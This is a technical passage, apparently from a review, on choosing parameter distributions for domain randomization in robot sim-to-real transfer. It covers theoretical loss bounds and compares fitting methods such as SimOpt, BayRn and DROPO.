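Total variation distance also ignores how similar two environments are. If every cart has a friction coefficient between 0.0280 and 0.0281, and the engineer assumes a range from 0.0281 to 0.0282, the distance is 1, its maximum, although hardly any controller would behave differently. Rimon and colleagues account for similarity in a second result. If the probabilities of the next state and cost change by at most C_g per unit change in the parameters, the total cost of a fixed policy changes by at most C_max · C_g ·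 T² per unit. The T² makes this bound loose for long episodes as well.

The basic bound is useful only for a fleet of robots, not for a single robot. If a single robot's friction is exactly 0.028, the true distribution puts all its probability on that value, so its total variation distance from any density is 1, even from an excellent posterior with a standard deviation of 0.0001.

### A wrong prior in Thompson sampling

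Some agents carry a distribution over environments with them and update it as they act. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study what happens when such an agent starts from the wrong prior. Their main setting is the bandit problem, in which the environment has no changing state. It is just a list of the mean rewards of the available actions, and the agent doesn't know the list. Thompson sampling, a common algorithm for this problem, works as follows:

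1. Draw one list of mean rewards at random from the current posterior, which at the start is the prior.
2. Take the action with the highest mean reward on that list.
3. Observe the reward, update the posterior, and repeat until H steps have passed.

The random draw makes the agent explore. An action that probably isn't the best still ranks first in some draws, so the agent occasionally tries it.

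Suppose that within any one environment the mean rewards of the actions differ by at most B. Then Thompson sampling with the wrong prior earns at most

2H² · B · TV

less than Thompson sampling with the right prior, where TV is the total variation distance between the two priors. This holds for priors of any form and any number of actions. But an agent can't lose more than B per step, or BH in total, and the bound reaches BH when TV is 1/(2H). For 50 steps, that is a distance of 0.01. Two normal distributions with the same standard deviation are already that far apart when their means differ by 2.5 percent of it. For any larger error, the bound gives no information.

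One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the wrong prior can change the agent's choice, and the other from the loss that can follow. Simchowitz and colleagues show that, on average over the histories the agent may see, the posteriors from the two priors are at most twice as far apart as the priors. At each step, the wrong prior therefore changes the agent's choice with probability at most 2 · TV. Over H steps, the histories of agents using the two priors differ with probability at most 2H · TV. If they differ, the loss is at most BH, so the expected loss is at most 2H² · B · TV.

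The basic bound has no second factor of H because it assumes the agent is optimal for its assumed distribution. Step 3 of that proof compares the two policies under q and uses the fact that π_q is at least as good there. Thompson sampling doesn't maximize expected reward under its own prior, so this step fails, and the proof has to follow the two agents' behavior step by step. A wrong prior can even help Thompson sampling by accident. With 50 steps and a distance of 0.01, an agent that plans optimally for the wrong prior loses at most 2 percent of BH, while the bound for Thompson sampling allows a loss of the full BH.

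Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the loss can grow quadratically with H. For mean rewards between 0 and 1, some pairs of priors cause a loss of nearly H² · TV/2, a quarter of the upper bound. These are worst cases, with many more actions than steps and priors much closer together than 1/H. Domain randomization resembles the optimal planner more than it resembles Thompson sampling, because training searches for the policy with the highest average return under p(ξ). The linear bound is therefore the relevant one, to the extent that training comes close to that policy.

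The prior's dependence structure matters in one of the paper's simulations, which has six actions in two groups of three. Mean rewards are highly correlated within each group, and each episode lasts ten steps. One agent learned the prior's means from earlier episodes but assumed independent actions with unit variance. Another learned the covariances too. Both soon did better than an agent with a fixed wrong prior. After 5,000 exploratory episodes, the agent that had learned the covariances was competitive with one given the true prior, while the agent that assumed independence leveled off at a much lower reward.

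### Why memory helps

A wrong prior may hardly matter over a long enough horizon. Bayesian agents should eventually behave optimally if the prior gives the true environment any positive probability, a condition known informally as a "grain of truth". Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this helps little when time is short. For example, a news website may get only a few chances to recommend articles to a new visitor before they leave.

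A policy needs memory to use the evidence. Suppose a cart is either light or heavy, and the policy earns a point at each step if it applies the voltage that suits the cart. The assumed odds are 100 to 1 that the cart is light, but it is heavy. If the current state alone doesn't reveal the mass, a policy without memory applies the voltage for a light cart at every step and earns none of the 500 points available in a 500-step episode.

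A policy with memory can compare the cart's motion with the motion each mass would produce. Suppose each step's motion is twice as likely for a heavy cart as for a light one. The odds in favor of a light cart then fall to 50 to 1, then 25 to 1, and drop below even after seven steps. The policy then switches to the right voltage, having lost only seven points. If the assumed odds had been 10,000 to 1, it would have lost 14. Making the prior a hundred times worse adds seven points to the loss because each step halves the odds.

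Missing support is more serious than a wrong shape, because if the assumed probability of a heavy cart is zero, no amount of evidence can raise it. In domain randomization, a very low probability may be nearly as bad, because the policy has to learn to recognize a heavy cart from examples, of which it will see few.

The cart also makes recovery easy because its motion reveals its mass whichever voltage the controller applies. In a bandit problem, by contrast, the agent may have to try an action to learn about it. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) warns that Thompson sampling may rarely try the best action if the prior makes it seem too unlikely to be best. In the worst case, the loss per step never goes away. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) says that Thompson sampling's behavior is poorly understood when all of the agent's models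 are wrong.

### Bounds for uniform randomization

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, analyze the case that the basic bound can't handle, a single real system. They compare the trained policy with the best policy for that system, which is a higher standard than the best policy for a distribution. The simulator can take M forms, all equally likely in training. The analysis makes several assumptions:

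- One of the M forms matches the real system exactly.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1.
- Training finds the best possible policy with memory for the average over all M forms.
- In every form, some policy can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. D is called the diameter.

In the easier case, any two forms differ clearly somewhere. For at least one state and action, the L1 distance between their probabilities for the next state is at least δ. The loss over an episode of H steps is then at most a constant times

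D · M³ · log(MH) · log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴

where S is the number of states. This grows only with powers of the logarithm of H, so in a long episode nearly all the loss occurs early, before the policy has identified the system. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, whose main results concern the consistency of fitted normal distributions, remove H from the squared logarithm. For large M and H, this reduces the growth from M³ log³(MH) to M³ log(MH).

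Without the separation condition, two forms may be so similar that the policy can never tell them apart. The bound becomes a constant times

D · √(M³ · H · log(MH))

The total loss may now grow with the square root of H, but the loss per step still shrinks toward zero. Chen and colleagues also prove that, for large enough problems, every policy loses at least a constant times √(DMH) on some set of M forms. The bound's dependence on H is therefore nearly the best possible, although the M³ under the root may be too pessimistic. The M³ factor makes the bound useless for most robots. With a diameter of 10 and ten forms, and ignoring the constant and the logarithm, the bound exceeds the total reward unless the episode lasts more than 100,000 steps.

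The proof shows that the bound depends on the probability the distribution gives the real system. Suppose the M forms are equally likely and some policy loses at most C in each of them. Its average loss is then at most C, and so is the trained policy's, because training maximizes the average return. No loss can be negative, so the trained policy loses at most M · C in the real system, and it reaches that limit only if it loses nothing in the other forms. If the forms have unequal probabilities, the same argument gives a bound of C divided by the probability of the real form, so halving that probability doubles the bound.

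The rest of the proof constructs a policy with a small C. In the separated case, the policy picks two of the remaining forms, goes to the state where they differ most, repeatedly takes the action that tells them apart, and discards the form that fits the results worse. After at most M − 1 rounds, one form remains, and the policy acts optimally for it. In the other case, the policy acts as if the most favorable remaining form were true and discards that form if the observed transitions deviate too far from its predictions. The trained policy need not follow either procedure, as long as it does at least as well on average.

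Two examples in the paper show how the guarantee can fail. In the first, the agent starts by choosing one of M actions, each of which leads to a place it can never leave. Only one action leads to reward, and which one depends on the form of the environment. Memory doesn't help because the agent gets evidence about the form only after it has made the one choice that matters. The assumption about the diameter rules out this case.

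The second example has two actions. The first earns 0.5 per step in every form of the system. The second earns 1 in one form and less than 0.25 in all the others. If an episode has H steps and there are 4H + 5 forms (205 for 50 steps), trying the second action lowers the expected total reward, so the policy with the best average under a uniform distribution never tries it. If the real system is the exception, that policy earns 25 points over 50 steps instead of 50. This happens even though training included the real system and the policy has a perfect memory, because the uniform distribution made that system too rare to be worth looking for.

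With continuous parameters, the probability of drawing the exact real system is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore use the probability of drawing a simulator close to it, and assume that the trained policy earns similar returns in such simulators. The bound again has this probability in the denominator. If there are ten independent uniform parameters and "close" means within a particular tenth of each range, the probability is one in ten billion. The theorem still guarantees that the loss per step approaches zero as the episode gets longer, but the bound is too loose to be informative for episodes of realistic length.

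The assumptions also exclude most robots. Xu and Tran note that, to their knowledge, all bounds of this kind require a finite set of actions, but motor voltages are continuous. The real system is also rarely one that the simulator can represent exactly. *SPiDR* (2025), which concerns tasks with a safety limit on some expected cost, gives an example in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to the real system, yet domain randomization produces an action that violates the limit in reality, whatever the training distribution.

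### Estimating the density without a family

If the loss depends on the distance between the densities, one remedy is to estimate p(ξ) from data without assuming its shape. Rimon and colleagues use a kernel density estimate, which places a small hump of probability on each observed value and averages the humps. For n observed parameter vectors ξ₁, …, ξₙ with d parameters each,

p̂(ξ) = (1 / (n · h^d)) · Σᵢ K((ξ − ξᵢ) / h)

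where K is the shape of the hump, usually a standard normal density, and h is its width, called the bandwidth. The estimate can have as many peaks as the data suggest, and it can reflect dependence between parameters, because each hump sits on a complete observed vector.

A bandwidth that is too large or too small distorts the estimate. For the controller whose delay is usually 10 milliseconds but sometimes 40, normal humps with a bandwidth of 2 milliseconds give an estimate with two clear peaks. With a bandwidth of 20 milliseconds, the peaks merge into one, and about 28 percent of the probability falls on negative delays. A very small bandwidth turns the estimate into a row of spikes at the sampled values. Rimon and colleagues show that the engineer can cut off the estimate at known limits, such as zero, without losing the guarantee.

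The guarantee needs a bounded density that doesn't change too abruptly. For some α between 0 and 1 and some constant C, the densities at two points must differ by at most C times the distance between the points to the power α. With α = 1, the density has a limited slope. With probability at least 1 − 1/n, the largest error of the estimate at any point is then at most a constant times

h^α + √(log n / (n · h^d))

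The first term is the error from blurring, which grows with the bandwidth. The second is the error from having a finite sample, and it grows as the bandwidth shrinks. Balancing the two gives a bandwidth of (log n / n)^(1/(2α+d)) and an error proportional to

(log n / n)^(α/(2α+d))

The number of parameters is in the exponent, which makes the method expensive in high dimensions. With α = 1 and ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes 2^(d+2) times as many samples:

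| Parameters | Samples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times as many |
| 2 | 16 times |
| 5 | 128 times |
| 10 | 4,096 times |
| 15 | 131,072 times |

If an engineer knows the right family, halving the error takes about four times as many samples, whatever the number of parameters. Simchowitz and colleagues prove rates of this kind for independent beta priors and for joint normal priors with unknown correlations. More parameters still require more data, but the number of episodes in their guarantees grows only as the square of the number of actions for the beta priors and as the fourth power for the normal ones. If the family is wrong, the error eventually stops falling, whereas the kernel estimate keeps improving slowly.

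Rimon and colleagues turn the density error into a bound on the loss by multiplying the largest pointwise error by the volume of the parameter space, which bounds the L1 distance, and inserting the result into the basic bound. The resulting bound grows linearly with the number of steps and shrinks very slowly with n when there are many parameters. They compare it with an earlier analysis by Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, who trained a policy directly on the sampled environments without estimating a density. That earlier bound shrinks as n^(−1/4), which matches the kernel rate for two parameters and is faster for more than two. However, it requires every transition that is possible in one environment to be possible in all of them, and its constant can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Rimon and colleagues conclude that the direct approach seems preferable for short tasks that meet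 the transition condition, and the density estimate for long tasks with few parameters.

If there are only finitely many possible environments, an engineer can count how often each occurs instead of using a kernel. The guaranteed bound on the loss then shrinks roughly as the square root of the number of environments divided by n. For example, a company with carts from two suppliers could count the carts from each, if it can tell the suppliers apart.

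In robotics, the more basic difficulty is getting the samples. Each sample ξᵢ is the complete parameter vector of a separate environment, drawn independently from p(ξ) and known exactly, so a thousand recordings of one cart count as one sample. If a company measured ten parameters on each of 1,000 robots, halving the error would take about four million robots. A laboratory with one robot has one sample, so its estimate would be a single hump whose width the engineer has to make up.

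### Reducing the dimension

The rate improves if the parameters vary mainly in a few directions. For example, all the masses of a robot's links may rise and fall together because they come from the same batch of material. Rimon and colleagues propose finding such directions with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions in which the sampled vectors vary most:

1. Project the n parameter vectors onto the d′ directions with the greatest variance.
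2. Fit a kernel density estimate in those d′ dimensions.
3. Map the estimate back to the original d parameters and train on it.

The exponent in the density error then contains d′ instead of d. If 15 parameters vary in only three directions, halving that error takes 32 times as many samples instead of 131,072 times as many. But the bound gains a second term for the variation that the projection discards. This term grows with the square of the number of steps, since slightly wrong parameters affect every transition. Part of it shrinks with more data, but the part due to real variation outside the chosen directions does not.

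PCA also works only when the parameters lie near a flat subspace, and in the paper's test problem they lie on a curve. An agent moves in a plane and must find a goal hidden somewhere on a semicircle. The angle alone specifies the goal, but no straight line passes near all the possible positions. Rimon and colleagues therefore replaced PCA with a neural network for the experiments.

VariBAD Dream builds on VariBAD, a method by Zintgraf and colleagues for training policies that adapt to new tasks. An encoder with memory summarizes the agent's experience as a distribution over short vectors, here with five numbers, and the policy receives this summary along with the current state. A decoder learns to predict rewards from the same vectors. By the end of an episode, the vector should describe the task fairly well, so it can stand in for the unknown ξᵢ. VariBAD Dream fits a kernel density estimate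 to these final vectors and draws new ones from it to create imaginary tasks. The decoder supplies the rewards for these tasks, and the policy trains on them alongside the real ones.

The experiments varied the number of training tasks and tested each policy on 50 new ones, with 15 random seeds:

| Training tasks | Result on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 10 | both methods generalized poorly, to a similar degree |
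| 20 | higher return with VariBAD Dream |
| 30 | higher return with VariBAD Dream |
| 40 | no advantage, since plain VariBAD was already near optimal |

Rimon and colleagues call the improvement modest. The pattern is plausible, because smoothing can fill gaps between examples but can't replace examples that are mostly missing, and it adds nothing once the examples are dense. They also tried making new tasks from random weighted averages of the vectors, which worked less well with 20 and 30 training tasks. They suggest the shape of the problem may explain this, since there are no goals inside the semicircle. Averages can land in that empty region, while a narrow kernel stays close to the observed tasks.

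The experiment doesn't closely resemble robust control. The tasks differ in where the goal is, not in masses or friction, and they vary along one dimension, where density estimation is easiest. The goals are uniformly distributed along the semicircle, and a uniform density violates the theorem's smoothness condition because it drops abruptly to zero at its ends. The improvement at 20 and 30 tasks is therefore evidence for the method in a case that the theorem doesn't cover.

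## Fitting a normal distribution to data from the real system

A laboratory with one machine has too few samples for a kernel density estimate, but it can record how the machine moves. Several methods therefore assume a simple family of distributions, usually the normal, and use real data to fit the distribution's parameters φ. Three well-known methods are SimOpt, Bayesian domain randomization and DROPO, which differ mainly in what they optimize.

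### Matching simulated motion to real motion

Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, introduced SimOpt, which alternates between training a policy and correcting the distribution. The distribution is a joint normal with a full covariance matrix, so it can represent correlations between parameters. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy in simulators drawn from the current distribution.
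2. Run the policy a few times on the real robot and record the observations oₜ.
3. Draw many parameter vectors ξ, run the same policy in each simulator, and compute the discrepancy between the simulated and real recordings:

   D(ξ) = w₁ Σₜ |W(oₜ,sim − oₜ,real)| + w₂ Σₜ |W(oₜ,sim − oₜ,real)|²

   where W, w₁ and w₂ are weights chosen by hand.
4. Shift the distribution toward the vectors with a low discrepancy.

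The last step uses relative entropy policy search, which needs only the sampled vectors and their costs, not derivatives of the simulator. It gives each vector a weight that falls exponentially with its cost, then fits the new normal distribution to the weighted vectors. It also limits how far the distribution can move in one update, because the recordings come from a policy trained under the old one. The limit applies to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

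D_KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(ξ) log( p(ξ)/q(ξ) ) dξ

which is zero when p and q are equal and becomes large when q gives very low density to values that are likely under p. Chebotar and colleagues set the limit to 1. If a single mean moved and nothing else changed, one update could shift it by about 1.4 standard deviations.

In one task, a robot arm swings a peg on a soft rope into a hole. The 35 unknown parameters describe the arm, rope, peg and hole. Each round used three real runs and three updates, with 9,600 simulated runs per update. After two rounds, the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. A second robot opened a drawer in all 20 trials after one round. Neither task required measuring the reward on the real robot, and the peg task did not require tracking how the rope bends.

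A joint normal distribution over 35 parameters has 665 separate means, variances and covariances. Six real runs can't determine that many numbers, so the final distribution must depend heavily on the starting distribution and the update rule. The final distribution still captured one plausible correlation between the compliance and damping of the robot's joints, which partly compensate for each other.

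Moving the mean can also make the distribution cover values it originally missed. In a simulated version of the drawer task, training worked when the cabinet's position had a standard deviation of 2 cm, but not 10 cm. SimOpt started from the narrow distribution and reached a cabinet 15 cm away in three rounds and one 22 cm away in five.

The normal distribution's usual weaknesses remain. The starting distribution for the drawer handle's friction had a mean of 0.001 and a variance of 0.5, so nearly half its draws would be negative unless the software clips or transforms them. Chebotar and colleagues also note that they learned only distributions with a single peak and left those with several peaks to future work.

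### Searching for the distribution that trains the best policy

Bayesian domain randomization, or BayRn, does not compare recordings at all. Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, define a two-level problem:

maximize over φ:  J_real(π_φ),  where π_φ maximizes E_{ξ∼p_φ}[ J(π, ξ) ]

BayRn's lower level is ordinary domain randomization. Its upper level searches for the means and variances, φ, that produce the policy with the highest return on the real system. Vuong and colleagues' search had the same structure, but BayRn is designed to need few real evaluations. It fits a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model of an unknown function, to the pairs of φ and real return observed so far. The Gaussian process predicts the return for every untried φ, with an uncertainty, and BayRn next tries the φ with the largest expected improvement.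 The engineer chooses a distribution family for each environment parameter and an allowed range for each mean and variance. The Gaussian process needs about five to ten initial trials before its predictions are useful.

The experiments used normal distributions for masses and lengths and uniform ones for friction and damping. One robot had to swing up a pendulum at the end of a rotating arm, and another had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Policies trained without randomization solved both tasks in simulation but failed on the hardware. On the pendulum, the median policies from BayRn, SimOpt and fixed randomization all succeeded, but results with fixed randomization varied much more. BayRn also did better than fixed randomization on the ball and cup. SimOpt could not run on that task because the policy records no observations. The means and variances of the fixed distributions were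 drawn at random from the allowed ranges, so these distributions represent an uninformed guess rather than the best guess an engineer could make.

BayRn found a narrow distribution for the pendulum. Its standard deviations were between 1 and 5 percent of the means, and the means were within 5 percent of the data-sheet values. Muratore and colleagues believe that even such small differences, together, change the dynamics enough to explain why the policies trained without randomization failed.

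Both methods can fail when policy training fails. SimOpt sometimes settled on extreme parameter values, which produced a useless policy, and the data recorded with that policy made the next fit even worse. BayRn uses only the return from the real system, so it can't distinguish a policy that failed to train from one that trained well but did not transfer. Repeating any training run that scores poorly in simulation reduces this problem.

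Because BayRn optimizes the real return, p_φ does not have to resemble the true distribution. For the robot with two kinds of surface, a narrow normal distribution around 0.2 leaves out half of the surfaces, but it leads to a setting of 0.2, which no other single setting beats. The normal distribution with the correct mean and variance leads to a setting of 0.5, which almost always fails. BayRn could find the narrow distribution if its test runs included both kinds of surface.

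Assuming a normal distribution starts to limit performance when the robot gets two attempts per surface. Under any normal distribution, the best pair of settings covers one unbroken interval, 0.6 wide and centered on the mean, and no such pair succeeds on more than about half of the real surfaces. The pair 0.2 and 0.8 nearly always works, but no choice of mean and variance leads to it.

### Maximizing the likelihood of recorded transitions

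DROPO, by Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *DROPO*, needs the real robot only once before the final test, to record some motion. The recording can come from any safe policy or from a person guiding the arm by hand. It consists of transitions, each with a state sₜ, an action aₜ and the next state sₜ₊₁. DROPO gives each parameter an independent normal distribution, cut off two standard deviations from the mean, and redraws impossible values such as negative masses. It fits the means and standard deviations as follows:

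1. Draw K parameter vectors from the current distribution.
2. For each recorded transition, set the simulator to sₜ, apply aₜ once with each of the K vectors, and note the K resulting states.
3. Compute the mean s̄ and the covariance of these states, and add a small constant ε to each variance: Σ = Cov + εI.
4. Compute the log-likelihood of the real next state under a normal distribution with this mean and covariance. Apart from a constant, it is

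   −½ [ log det Σ + (sₜ₊₁ − s̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (sₜ₊₁ − s̄) ]

5. Add up the log-likelihoods of all transitions, and use CMA-ES, an optimizer that needs no derivatives, to find means and standard deviations that raise the total.

The simulator can also run for several recorded actions before the comparison, so that differences in the parameters have a larger effect relative to the noise. Once the fit has converged, ordinary domain randomization trains a policy on the fitted distribution.

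The two terms of the log-likelihood pull in opposite directions. Suppose the state is a single number, the simulated next states have variance v, and their mean misses the real next state by e. The log-likelihood is then

−½ [ log(v + ε) + e²/(v + ε) ]

A larger v reduces the penalty for a miss but increases the logarithm. If v is the same for all transitions, the total is highest when v equals the mean squared error minus ε, or zero if ε is larger than the mean squared error.

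With ε = 0, the fit attributes every unexplained difference, including sensor noise, to variation in the domain parameters. With a large ε, it attributes every difference to noise, and the distribution shrinks to a single parameter vector. Tiboni and colleagues recommend raising ε until the mean squared error no longer falls noticeably. DROPO uses data instead of hand-picked ranges, but the width of the fitted distribution still depends on ε, which someone has to set by judgment.

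Minimizing squared error directly would always remove the distribution's spread. If C(ξ) is the error with parameters ξ, its average under any distribution can't be lower than its minimum, which a point mass at the best ξ attains. DROID, an earlier method that replays a human demonstration and minimizes the squared distance to it, lost its spread this way. *A User's Guide to Calibrating Robotics Simulators* (2020) applied SimOpt's cost to fixed recordings, and Tiboni and colleagues report that this also gave point estimates.

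They argue that the original SimOpt avoids the problem because a policy trained on a single set of parameter values would transfer badly and increase the discrepancy. That is true of SimOpt's stated goal, but each update holds the policy fixed and minimizes an average cost, which favors a narrower distribution. The limit on the KL divergence slows the narrowing, but minimizing the cost still favors it.

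| | SimOpt | BayRn | DROPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | a few runs of each new policy | the return of each new policy | one fixed set of recordings |
| What it optimizes | discrepancy between recordings | return on the real system | likelihood of the recorded next states |
| Fitted distribution | joint normal | independent normal or uniform | independent truncated normal |
| Main requirement | robot available during training | robot available and reward measurable | full state measured, and a simulator that can start from it |

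*Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark* (Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues, 2022) compared these methods and DROID on four simulated walking and running robots with 4 to 30 unknown parameters. The quality of the current policy limited SimOpt and BayRn, because that policy determines the data for the next round. DROID and DROPO sometimes failed when replaying recorded actions in simulation without feedback to correct the motion.

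Fitting any family of distributions to recorded motion also requires informative data. For example, a recording in which an object never moves contains no information about its friction.

### A spread that compensates for a wrong simulator

Tiboni and colleagues first tested DROPO on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With fixed masses and eight seconds of recordings, it recovered all four masses to the gram. DROPO needed only ten transitions for a close estimate when the data had almost no noise, and several hundred when the data was noisier. Needing so little data is a strong argument for a simple family of distributions, which has few parameters to estimate.

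In the next test, three of the masses were redrawn every 25 transitions from independent normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.25 kg. DROPO recovered these standard deviations, while DROID's fitted distribution shrank to a point. The true distribution was normal, as DROPO assumes, so the test shows only that DROPO can recover the parameters when the assumed shape is correct.

In the third test, the simulator's torso was 1 kg too light, and the fit could not correct this because only the other three masses were adjustable. Another copy of the simulator, with constant masses, served as the real system.

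| Part | True mass (kg) | DROPO: mean and standard deviation | DROID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso | 3.53 | 2.53, fixed | 2.53, fixed |
| Thigh | 3.93 | 4.71 ± 0.67 | 4.02 |
| Leg | 2.71 | 3.18 ± 0.21 | 3.59 |
| Foot | 5.09 | 4.39 ± 0.83 | 4.85 |

With the wrong torso, no single set of masses reproduces every recorded transition. DROPO therefore widened the distribution, because varying the masses more also varies the simulated next states more, which makes the real ones more likely. Policies trained on this wider distribution performed almost as well in the correct simulator as policies trained there directly, and much better than those from DROID. A few of the randomly chosen uniform ranges also worked well, so trial and error might have solved the task too.

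The fitted spread represents the simulator's error as if it were variation in the parameters. It doesn't describe real variation in the masses, which were constant, or a belief about their values, since the fitted means moved away from the true ones. The truncated distribution allows no leg mass below about 2.77 kg, so training excluded the true value of 2.71 kg. The policy still transferred, so when the simulator is wrong, the training distribution doesn't have to include the true parameters for transfer to succeed.

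Such compensation may work only for motions like those in the recordings. *Physical AI* warns that learned corrections to simulators can also compensate for an error elsewhere in the system, and recommends testing at speeds, loads and contact points outside the fitting data. The Hopper recordings came from partly trained policies for the same hopping task, so the experiment did not include such a test.

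### Real robots and the comparison with BayesSim

In DROPO's first test on hardware, a robot had to hit a hockey puck so that the puck stopped at a target. Tiboni and colleagues fitted 18 parameters to 37.5 seconds of recordings. DROPO and DROID both did significantly better than uniform ranges chosen at random, and did not differ significantly from each other. The robot chooses a single stroke and can't correct it afterward, which may explain why training with varied parameters brought no extra benefit.

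In the second task, a robot arm pushed a box to a fixed position. Heavy bolts on one side of the box and bubble wrap on the other moved its center of mass away from the middle. The data were one 13-second recording of a person guiding the arm. DROPO was consistently more accurate than the other methods and left the box as little as 2 cm from the target. DROID, BayesSim and the random uniform ranges performed similarly on average.

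Tiboni and colleagues attribute this success to combining accurate identification with randomization. But the fitted distribution had almost no spread. The standard deviation was about 0.01 percent of the mean for the box's mass, below 1 percent for the friction coefficients, and less than a millimeter for the center of mass. DROPO's advantage over DROID therefore probably came from its different mean values, such as a mass of 1.07 kg instead of 0.83 kg. One coordinate of the center of mass ended at the limit of its allowed range, which suggests that the fit may have been compensating for some other error.

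A simulated version of the task gives better evidence of whether a method recovers the spread of the parameters, because the box's properties changed after each of 50 recorded pushes. Policies trained on DROPO's fitted distribution performed close to those trained on the true distribution, while DROID's policies did worse than even those trained on random uniform ranges. DROPO's fit was still too narrow. Its standard deviation for the box's mass was 0.11 kg, while the true value was 0.3 kg.

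BayesSim is the most relevant comparison for the choice of distribution family, because it uses a neural network to estimate a mixture of normal distributions, which can have several peaks and correlations. On Hopper with fixed masses and no noise, it estimated the thigh's mass as 5.34 kg, when the true value was 3.93 kg. From the real box recording, one version placed the center of mass more than 20 cm from the middle, far outside the box. Another version gave more sensible values but sometimes predicted a negative mass. In the simulated pushing task, BayesSim's means for the mass and both friction coefficients were closer to the true values than DROPO's were, but its estimate of the center of mass was again very poor.

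Several features of the comparison limit what it says about the family:

- BayesSim's training runs normally use the same policy that collected the real data. Human demonstrations have no such policy, so Tiboni and colleagues replayed the recorded actions in each simulator instead.
- The network learned only from simulated runs. A real recording that no parameter vector can reproduce is unlike anything in its training data, which they suspect caused the poor estimates.
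- BayesSim expects each run to have constant parameters. For the Hopper test with changing masses, they applied it separately to many settings and averaged the results.
- The main tables reduce each BayesSim mixture to independent normal distributions, although an appendix shows the full results. In the Hopper tests with changing masses, the mixtures had effectively one peak anyway.

The results favor DROPO as an estimator when recordings are short and the simulator is imperfect. They don't show that real parameters are normally distributed, because none of the simulated tests used a true distribution with two peaks or a strong skew. BayesSim's mixture can also represent a single normal distribution, so its errors came from how it learned, not from the shapes it could represent.

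### The fit with unlimited data from one system

Fickinger and colleagues prove what this kind of fit returns as the amount of data grows. They analyze the exact likelihood of the randomized simulator, not DROPO's approximation to it. If P_ξ(s′ | s, a) is the probability density of the next state with parameters ξ, the randomized simulator has the mixture density

q_φ(s′ | s, a) = E_{ξ∼p_φ}[ P_ξ(s′ | s, a) ]

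and the fit maximizes the average log-likelihood of N recorded transitions:

L_N(φ) = (1/N) Σᵢ log q_φ(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

The transitions come independently from one real system, which the simulator reproduces exactly at some parameters ξ*. The theorem also needs four assumptions:

- *Regularity:* the next-state densities have a common upper bound and change continuously with ξ.
- *Compactness:* the allowed means form a closed, bounded set, and the variances have an upper limit.
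- *Positivity:* under every allowed φ, the mixture density of every recorded transition is at least some constant c > 0.
- *Identifiability:* at the states and actions in the data, only the point mass at ξ* reproduces the real next-state probabilities.

As the amount of data grows, the fitted mean then converges in probability to the true parameters ξ*, and the fitted covariance to zero.

The proof has three steps. First, the expected log-likelihood equals a constant minus the average KL divergence between the real next-state distribution and the mixture. Second, that divergence is zero only if the two distributions are equal, and by identifiability they are equal only for the point mass at ξ*. Third, the other assumptions ensure that L_N is close to its expected value for all φ at once. Any φ far from the true optimum has an expected log-likelihood lower by a fixed margin, so it eventually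 can't maximize L_N. If the log-likelihood also changes at a limited rate with φ, convergence is almost sure.

The normal shape stops mattering because every suitable family shrinks to the same point mass at ξ*. A uniform distribution becomes that point mass when its interval shrinks to zero length, and a mixture does when its peaks merge and narrow to zero width. Fickinger and colleagues describe the normal family as only a modeling choice and say that any other family meeting the assumptions would work. The family must include the point mass at ξ*, so a uniform distribution of fixed width would not qualify.

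The assumptions exclude some common cases. A deterministic simulator violates regularity because its next state is a single point, which has no density. Adding noise, as DROPO does with ε, solves this. Normally distributed noise violates positivity because its density approaches zero far from the mean, but Fickinger and colleagues show that a weaker condition on the tails is enough for convergence in probability.

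Whether the parameter distribution is identifiable depends on the recorded data. Suppose a motor's force equals its strength times the voltage, plus noise, and both the strength and the amount of noise are unknown. If every recorded voltage is the same, a variable strength with little noise produces the same scatter as a constant strength with more noise. Recording at different voltages distinguishes these cases, because scatter from a variable strength grows with the voltage. Without such data, the fit approaches a set of equally good distributions, some wide and some narrow, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the engineer gets.

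### Little data, a varying fleet or a wrong simulator

The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, and with little data the fitted spread is a poor measure of uncertainty. Suppose an engineer measures the constant friction of one cart four times, with normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is known to be 0.004. With a flat prior, the posterior for the friction has a standard deviation of 0.002. The maximum-likelihood variance of the friction is the observed variance minus 0.004², or zero if that is negative. In about 74 percent of such experiments it is zero, and the engineer would train at a single friction value while still unsure of the right one.

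If the simulator can't reproduce the real system, the fit converges to the distribution whose predicted transitions are closest in KL divergence to the real ones. Fickinger and colleagues bound the resulting loss by the policy's loss in the fitted model plus a multiple of H²Δ, where H is the number of steps and Δ is the largest total variation distance between the real and fitted next-state distributions. The theorem gives the multiple as 4, but its proof gives 2. Even with a multiple of 2 and rewards of at most 1 per step, Δ must be below 0.001 for the bound to be informative in a 500-step episode. The fitted model in the bound redraws the parameters at every step instead of once per episode.

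The theorem does not cover a fleet whose parameters really vary. In that case the family can matter however much data there is. Consider the easiest version, in which an engineer measures ξ directly on many machines. As the number of machines grows, the average log-likelihood approaches

E_p[ log p_φ(ξ) ] = E_p[ log p(ξ) ] − D_KL(p‖p_φ)

where p is the true distribution. The first term on the right doesn't depend on φ, so maximum likelihood returns the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. For a normal family and a true distribution with mean m and variance v,

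E_p[ log p_φ(ξ) ] = −½ log(2πσ²) − (v + (m − μ)²) / (2σ²)

The expected log-likelihood is highest when the normal's mean μ and variance σ² equal the true mean m and variance v. With several parameters, the best-fitting joint normal has the true mean vector and covariance matrix. Skew, heavy tails and separate peaks affect the fit only through the mean and covariance.

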